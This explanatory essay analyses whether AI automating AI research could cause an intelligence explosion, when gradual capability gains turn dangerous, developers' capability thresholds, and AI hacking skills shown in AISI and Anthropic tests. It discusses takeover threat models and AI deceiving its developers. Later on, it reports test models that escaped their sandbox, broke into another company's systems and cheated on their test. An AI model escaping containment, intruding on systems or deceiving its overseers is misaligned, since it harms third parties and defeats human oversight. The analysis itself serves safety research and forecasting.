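growth in A per unit of time = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much research makes progress only ten times as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 1% rise in A increases efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. σ describes how easily more output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli keeps it between 0 and 1, so tasks are complements and a shortage on one limits total output.

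With chips and human researchers fixed, an explosion requires both:

efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

The efficiency condition requires the supply of AI labour, after discounting duplicated work, to grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The capability condition requires AI to take over human-only tasks fast enough that they don't hold back overall progress.

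Fast progress in AI's efficiency cannot make up for slow progress in the range of tasks it can do, or vice versa. If AI becomes extremely efficient but still can't do certain tasks, research is limited by how fast people can do them. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output to at most about 6 times what the human team produces alone, however many chips it had. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If AI instead learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

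### Estimating the returns

Each condition can be written as a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, it is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in natural logarithms, and that research staff grows about 2.4-fold, or 0.86. This gives efficiency returns of 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

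Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer. He also needs to know how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. The times people took on METR's longer tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. He credits 46% of the horizon's growth to software, since the rest came from extra compute and would stop if chips were fixed.

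This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The median across his simulations is lower, at 2.01, because the central values of several inputs are not in the middle of their ranges. The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers that figure to about 30%, which would reduce the returns to about 1.4.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

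### Why one growth rate matters so much

In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The central estimate of efficiency progress lies almost exactly on the threshold for an explosion, and the plausible range runs from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

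His central figure is a weighted average of four earlier estimates. Dividing each estimate by the growth in research staff shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

| Evidence on efficiency | Gain a year | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost net of hardware, science questions | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Training compute, text prediction | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Training compute, image recognition | 2.5× | 1.07 |
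| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 1.1× | 0.10 |

If Tadepalli had left out the lowest estimate and kept the other weights in proportion, the returns would have been 1.26. Counting the compute used in experiments as research effort raises the growth of that effort to 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.80. Other published estimates have central values from about 0.8 for computer chess to 1.9 for language models, and one study gives a range of 1 to 4.

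The ratio is also weak because its numerator relies mainly on prices from 2024 and 2025, while its denominator measures staff growth since late 2022. Tadepalli calls the data individually weak and "somewhat cobbled together". His model also leaves out experiments that need large amounts of compute, and it treats AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient.

### How much help one more point gives

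Cunningham and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in September by asking how much a better model helps its makers. By their figures, if compute is fixed, algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to gain one point on the ECI. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a one-point improvement in the model raises research effort by at least 15%.

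They compared this threshold with the record since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. If the 16-point gain accounted for all of that increase, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) is about 1.09). To meet the 15% threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

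The fourfold estimate is probably too high, since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would be at most about 4% per point. Anthropic reports that its contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. From that figure and standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that researchers' output had more than doubled. Colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and he valued a line of code written with AI the same as an older one.

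The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as these productivity estimates. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. If research effort has grown much more than threefold because developers now run so many coding agents, the threshold rises. As in Tadepalli's model, the conclusion can change depending on which published estimate of software progress is used.

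The average since 2025 may also understate the current effect, because a one-point gain probably helps research more when the model can already do a large part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger.

### What could break the loop

The most direct objection to an explosion is that some software improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute in larger runs. If past software progress needed growing runs, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find very little. The last row of the table of efficiency estimates puts returns in this case at 0.10, far too low for an explosion.

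Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 200 adds nothing unless the developer also gets more compute. With A at 200, doubling T to 200 quadruples capability to 40,000.

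They reply that researchers may have found methods for large runs because they were looking for them. A developer that expects five times as much compute next year has little reason to perfect small runs. If compute stopped growing, the same researchers, or AI systems, would look for methods that make better use of it, as university labs already do. This is plausible, but the evidence shows only modest gains. Efficiency in the NanoGPT speedrun improved about 1.6-fold a year, well below the 2.4-fold that Tadepalli's efficiency condition requires. However, far fewer people work on the speedrun than on AI at large companies, so a concentrated effort might do better.

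Experiments could be another bottleneck. A method that helps only in large runs is hard to test without one, and thousands of AI researchers would be competing for the same chips. In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated whether research labour can substitute for research compute. In their estimates, it substituted easily when they counted all research compute, but not at all when they counted only experiments near frontier size. The first result would allow an intelligence explosion without more chips, while the second would probably prevent one.

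AI labour may also run into diminishing returns faster than human labour does. METR researchers gave AI agents growing budgets to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents quickly found improvements at low cost, then roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' first gains cost more, about $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns held up much better. The agents' result comes from a single run, and later models may get further, but it suggests that many copies of a model working in parallel may mostly find the same easy improvements. Historical estimates of r cannot capture this effect, because they reflect duplication among people.

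The effect of data is less clear. Filtering web text better gives developers a mostly one-time gain, but training tasks for reinforcement learning could give repeated gains because AI systems can write both the tasks and the programs that check the answers. If better data accounts for most software progress, an explosion may depend on whether AI can keep producing useful tasks in fields where a program can't check the result.

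Progress might also speed up for a while and then stop at a bottleneck. Suppose a training run consists of two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the cost of that process to zero, the whole run would still cost half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts and think AI will probably cause some. They expect acceleration first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, possibly with little change elsewhere. A forecaster who saw only the first year of a growth spurt could easily mistake it for an explosion.

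### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered eleven weeks of work at that one company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

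METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, based mainly on Anthropic's private version of the ECI. Scores on that version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

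*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the company would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

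The 80% is the weakest number in the assessment. Nostalgebraist's comparison with OpenAI also casts doubt on it. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so a similar speed-up at Anthropic is not by itself evidence that AI is doing the research. METR's case rests on what it saw inside the company, most of which outsiders can't examine.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, and it said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, and most of its evidence concerns tasks with clear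 answers.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A doubling of speed is not in itself a software intelligence explosion. Evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be a pace that keeps rising as the models improve, by more than the growth in chips and staff can explain. One year of data with a single change in pace can't show that, because the extra help might have moved Anthropic to a faster but constant pace. The company's chips and staff were also growing throughout, so the assessment can't show what would have happened if both had stayed fixed.

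Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how these forces combine. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year and software progress slowed with it, METR's time horizon would double every 230 days. If AI assistance then doubled the pace across the industry, the doubling time would be 115 days, slightly shorter than the current 131. Progress that takes three years at the current rate would take more than five years with only the slowdown, and 18 months with only the doubled pace.

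## Judging when steady improvement becomes dangerous

A forecast of how fast models will improve does not say when they will become dangerous. That depends on how much ability a harmful task requires and on whether defences improve too. The case that no breakthrough is needed has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The general ability of leading models keeps rising.
2. Some harmful tasks require only enough general ability.
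3. Safeguards do not improve as fast as the models.
4. Therefore models can reach a harmful level of ability without a breakthrough.

AI will probably keep improving for the next few years, even if growth in compute slows. It is harder to know whether harmful tasks need something that current methods can't supply, or whether safeguards will fall behind. Anyone who rejects the conclusion that steady improvement can become dangerous has to dispute one of these points.

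The conclusion is only that models can reach a harmful level. They could do so over several years, with plenty of notice. People often confuse this with the claim that models will reach that level suddenly, partly because the best-known illustrations of the argument involve sudden change.

### Christiano's case for prosaic AI

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might build AI as capable as a human without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI and put the chance of it above 10%. Developers would probably train it by reinforcement learning. At the time, they knew how to reward results they could measure, such as profit, but not how to make a system pursue what people want.

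Christiano imagined a business run entirely by profit-maximising software. While the software is weak, the law can restrain it and the shareholders benefit. A much more capable version might sway government policy, or manipulate and extort people, until neither its owners nor the police could control it. Only its ability would have changed, not its goal or training method.

Prosaic AI could still depend on breakthroughs, because a method can raise capability well above its trend without explaining intelligence. The transformer is arguably an example. The claim that small improvements are enough therefore goes further than Christiano's.

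He concluded that researchers could start working on safety immediately, since dangerous AI might resemble the systems they already had. He thought access to the advanced system might make the work several times more efficient, but would not supply the missing ideas.

### Small gains on each step

Suppose a harmful task has 100 steps, all equally likely to succeed, and any mistake ruins it. The chance of completing the task is then the chance of completing one step correctly, raised to the power of 100.

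| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps gains less than one percentage point, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes and can complete chains of steps ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress appear to slow while the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially.

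Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumption that every step is equally reliable. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Models became less accurate as the task went on. Planting mistakes in their earlier answers reduced accuracy further, even in larger models, though not in reasoning models.

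Models completed far longer chains of steps when they wrote out their reasoning. Without doing so, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These results show that models can quickly become able to do long tasks, but they are poor evidence that small gains are enough to make this happen, since reasoning models were almost a breakthrough.

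### How quickly failure turns into success

METR's time horizon can be used to estimate how long a model series takes to go from usually failing at a task to usually completing it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would then complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks about a third as long as its 50% time horizon, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

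Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter, k, was about 0.6 for the agents, where 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower value means the rate falls as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents do better on very long tasks than he had predicted and worse on short ones. He also warned that two curves fit the data about equally well but give estimates that differ 20-fold for the length of task agents can do with 99% reliability.

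The falling failure rate may be misleading. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the agent fails the hard ones early and mostly easy ones remain, so the average failure rate falls even if the rate within each task is constant. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve across tasks cannot show whether the rate falls within tasks or only on average. Running the agent on the same task several times can help, because if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, the agent will succeed or fail consistently on each one. By Zhao's conversion, another team's results on repeated runs imply a k of about 1.6.

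The table is based on the current doubling time of 131 days and the assumption that a model with twice the time horizon of an older model does equally well on similar tasks that are twice as long.

| What goes from 10% to 90% | k | Doublings needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success across tasks of similar length | 0.6 | 7.4 | 32 months |
| Success on one task, constant failure rate | 1 | 4.4 | 19 months |
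| Success on one task, estimate from repeated runs | 1.6 | 2.8 | 12 months |

Average success can therefore rise gradually over nearly three years while individual tasks go from rare to routine success in about one year. For a forecaster worried about one particular attack, the average makes the pace look too slow and doesn't show when that attack will start to succeed routinely.

These times are rough. The estimate of 1.6 assumes that difficulty varies in the same way among short and long tasks. To read it as a failure rate that rises during a task, we must also assume that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this on two open reasoning models, and in all four experiments the models got the same early steps wrong more often when they had to do twice as many steps in total.

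### The chess example

A 2026 version of the argument distinguishes general skill, which improves gradually, from whether an AI system can do something people care about, such as outwit them. Its main recent example is programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was somewhat useful to programmers in February 2025, and nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 could do much of their work, with no apparent change in method. However, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up shortly before Opus 4.5 came out, so the underlying improvement may not have been steady.

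The same argument includes a chess example from Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic. Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

Elo ratings convert the gap between two players into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

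A player's expected score is 10% when rated 382 points below an opponent and 90% when rated 382 points above. Going from one to the other takes about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years at that rate adds only 500 points, which would take a player from 250 points behind to 250 ahead and raise the expected score from 19% to 81%. To go from 10% to 90% in ten years, programs would have had to gain at least 76 points a year.

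Progress may have been faster than average in that decade. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a jump in 2008 equal to four years of normal progress, or about 200 points at Jones's rate. That jump could explain most of the difference. It finds no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

Even 15 years is short compared with the time computers took to pass human players as a group. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, programs were playing at a human level by 1957 at the latest, but the best program did not overtake the highest human rating until 2006. The change looked sudden to any one grandmaster because that player's skill was a single point on a very long scale. An AI system that attacks many targets would likewise overcome the weakest long before the strongest, and people could learn from the early attacks.

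### Nuclear reactions and larger brains

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI progress with nuclear fission. In a chain reaction, each neutron that splits an atom can release others that split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one more on average, and it runs away if each leads to more than one. Adding a little uranium can push the average above one without any change in the physics.

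A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has practically none left after 1,000 generations if each generation is 1% smaller than the last, but about 21 million if each is 1% larger.

The supplement also notes that human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI will probably cross at least one such threshold, although nobody knows where it lies.

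*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives reasons to doubt that either analogy carries over. Most technologies improve continuously, because a version that lacks the last few innovations usually still works, just less well. The first guns were worse than crossbows and got better over centuries. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since a bomb does nothing until every part is in place. They are also a strange model for danger without breakthroughs, because a little more uranium was enough only after a series of major discoveries had made everything else ready.

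The closest parallel to a chain reaction in AI is the feedback from AI doing AI research. But AI already helps its makers a little, so this feedback need not become overwhelming all at once. Evolution selected for intelligence only indirectly and intermittently, so the apparent jump in human ability may reflect a period when it selected more strongly. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more capable, so they may never see an equivalent jump.

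These objections weaken the case for a sudden change more than the case for eventual danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument does not depend on thresholds, only on AI continuing to get better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They treat a possible threshold mainly as a reason to act early.

They also leave open whether existing methods will be enough. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another part of the supplement, says that minor adjustments might suffice or that the field might need new insights on the scale of past ones. If AI progress turned out to need breakthroughs, their case would survive, but the claim that steady improvement is sufficient would be wrong.

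### Whether some skills arrive early enough to warn people

A catastrophe caused by AI would probably take several skills, such as writing malicious software, persuading people and making long-term plans. If these skills arrive years apart, people can study the early ones before any system combines them all. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), Ord says a common forecasting mistake is to assume that capabilities arrive together. He notes that society encountered weaker versions of cars and guns first and learned from the manageable harms they caused.

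A lagging skill can delay the danger without making its arrival more gradual. Suppose a plan needs four skills and works only if all four succeed. If three succeed 95% of the time and the fourth 10%, the plan works about 9% of the time. Raising only the fourth to 95% makes the plan work about 81% of the time. The average of the four skills would have been high from the start, so a monitor would have done better to track the weakest one.

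Warnings are also less useful when progress is fast. Ord says that if AI research sped up enough to fit five years of progress into one, society might skip the intermediate failures that normally lead to regulation. Christiano expected very powerful AI to come years, rather than months or decades, before incredibly powerful AI. A few years is enough time for a company to change its safeguards, but may not be enough for governments to agree on a treaty.

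Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes how several smaller changes can multiply into a large increase in risk. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. More capable systems may be more likely to deceive their developers undetected. Companies will also give them more freedom and access, and the systems will be better at gaining power if they try. If three such factors each doubled, the risk would rise eightfold.

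Redwood Research guesses that AI able to triple the speed of AI research would carry risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, if its developer took no special precautions. The figure rises to 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold, and to 25% for AI that can fully automate it. Redwood Research calls these numbers very uncertain, so they illustrate the argument rather than support it. It also expects that by the time the risk is large, AI will be so obviously powerful that persuading people of the danger will be much easier.

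### Error correction and repeated attempts

The 100-step calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The agent may still finish the task despite the extra operations.

Agents can complete long tasks sooner if they can correct their own mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time and corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they do any damage. Each step then effectively succeeds 99.5% of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 61%. An agent can therefore cross a threshold by getting better at checking its work, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

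Some steps can't be retried. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run with 98 actions, only two of which changed anything in the outside world. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. It could easily have repeated most of the other 96 actions, but nobody can take back a message that someone has read. How reliably an agent could carry out a harmful plan depends mostly on how reliably it performs such irreversible steps.

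An attacker may also be able to repeat the attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and failures have no consequences, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Harm could then begin while the model still usually fails in tests. If a failed attempt would alert the authorities, a 10% chance might be too low for anyone to try. The level of ability that counts as dangerous therefore depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

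### Defenders improve too

Human grandmasters barely improved while chess programs got better, but people who defend computer networks or public health can improve too. The expected score depends only on the gap between the two Elo ratings, so the same formula also covers the case where both sides improve.

| Attackers' gain a year | Defenders' gain a year | Time for attackers to go from 10% to 90% |
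|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0 | 15 years |
| 50 points | 40 points | 76 years |
| 50 points | 50 points | Never |

A small difference between how fast models and safeguards improve has a large effect on when steady improvement becomes dangerous. Any estimate of the timing therefore depends most on the premise that safeguards improve more slowly, which may not hold in every field. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and often get access to them first. But they have to apply what they learn across many organisations, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't done so. Computer security has the best record for testing the premise.

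Ord thinks AI could speed up programming and capabilities research more than the alignment or governance work that safeguards against misaligned AI depend on. Developers would then reach each level of capability less prepared than they would at a slower pace.

### How developers use capability thresholds

Leading developers try to manage steady progress by choosing levels of ability in advance and stating what they will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

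By early 2026 Anthropic had found such levels hard to apply, and when it announced version 3.0 of the policy it called them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

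Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

| Threshold | Ability or use that crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
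| New chemical or biological weapons | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Has enough access and ability that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automated research | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or helps to double the pace of AI progress |

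Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one of these lines. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument that their systems are safe. This is more flexible than a fixed score, but it leaves more to the developer's judgement.

Even the numerical threshold is ambiguous. METR's interval for Anthropic's speedup, 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold, runs from below to above the doubling specified in the policy. Anthropic would also have to decide whether AI plausibly caused much of the increase and whether progress is likely to speed up further.

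OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability could create new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for omitting the details of the tests and the specific response to a Critical model.

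### How a test can miss a crossing

A developer tests individual models, so it sees capabilities rise in jumps even if the underlying methods improve smoothly. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it completes a certain 100-step task at least half the time, which requires 99.3% reliability on each step. One model has 98.5% reliability and completes the task 22% of the time. The next has 99.6% reliability and completes it 67% of the time. At the current pace of progress, the two models would be about eight months apart, and the company would not have tested any model close to the threshold.

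Testers might never see an even weaker model succeed. If it were 95% reliable at each step and they ran the task 50 times, it would have about a 75% chance of failing every time.

In its early policy, Anthropic tried to solve this problem with a safety margin, meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale beyond the tested model. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that margin, and that it had no techniques for predicting such margins with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting better results from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step, and so may have understated what it could do. At the same time, the company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

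If scale here means effective compute, a sixfold margin lasts about eight months when software improves threefold a year, because effective compute then grows about 15-fold a year. If software improves tenfold a year, the margin lasts five and a half months, which is shorter than the interval between tests.

Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. If it decides that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These rules make it less likely that a released model will cross a threshold unnoticed, but they help less when staff use an internal model for weeks before anyone decides that it poses those risks.

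OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its framework, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in computer security is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. After testing Astra for a few days, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical.

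The tests revealed the possible crossing before release, but OpenAI was already using Astra internally and had to pause work that did not meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, and put its largest planned run on hold. Eleven days after the first announcement, much of the work involving Astra was still waiting for safeguards that met the new standard.

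## Computer-security skills as a test of the argument

Computer security is the best-documented case of a model gaining a dangerous skill. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was far better than its predecessor at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic says it did not set out to teach the model this skill. If that is right, the case supports the premise that enough general ability is all some harmful tasks require. General improvement would explain less of the danger if Anthropic did train the model on attacks.

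### Test results since 2023

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Many of its security tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes progress up to April 2026. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

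Capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack usually combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built two simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. An attack on one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three of its ten attempts.

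In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six attempts out of ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard, doubling the success rate from 30% to 60% would require each step's reliability to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%. But ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version was better on this range. A model with a 45% chance of finishing each attempt would finish three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often.

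The other range, Cooling Tower, gives clearer evidence of improvement. It includes industrial control systems, and the April version got stuck before reaching them. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI also estimates a time horizon for security tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Its estimate three months earlier had been a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but the tasks were too short for AISI to measure by how much. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks longer than eight hours. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster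 trend.

### What the tests leave out

AISI gives the model network access at the start of each range. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

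The tests' token limits also make the models look weaker than they are. AISI lets a model use only 2.5 million tokens on each task to keep its time-horizon estimates comparable over the years. It allowed 100 million on the ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

An incident in July suggests that these skills can work outside a simulation. OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal security tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. We cannot tell from one successful intrusion how often such attempts would fail.

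### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated. An attacker has to find a flaw and then develop a way to exploit it, so Epoch AI considered these two skills separately.

Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting security flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into an index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics judged the two models about equally good based on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks that were too easy to show a difference.

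In Anthropic's own tests, the change was sudden. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Progress in finding flaws was more gradual. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and reports of such discoveries stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Opus 4.6 then found more than 500. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the AI tools they had already used. Epoch AI thinks the model's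 advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

Models had therefore been getting better at finding flaws, which is half of an attack, for about two years before they caught up on the other half. A forecaster who tracked only the number of flaws AI had found would have seen steady progress and missed the weaker skill that was limiting attackers.

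### Two explanations for the jump

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these skills, which they call "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". A model that understands a program well enough to repair a flaw will often understand it well enough to exploit the flaw too. Anthropic also reported large gains on many benchmarks unrelated to security.

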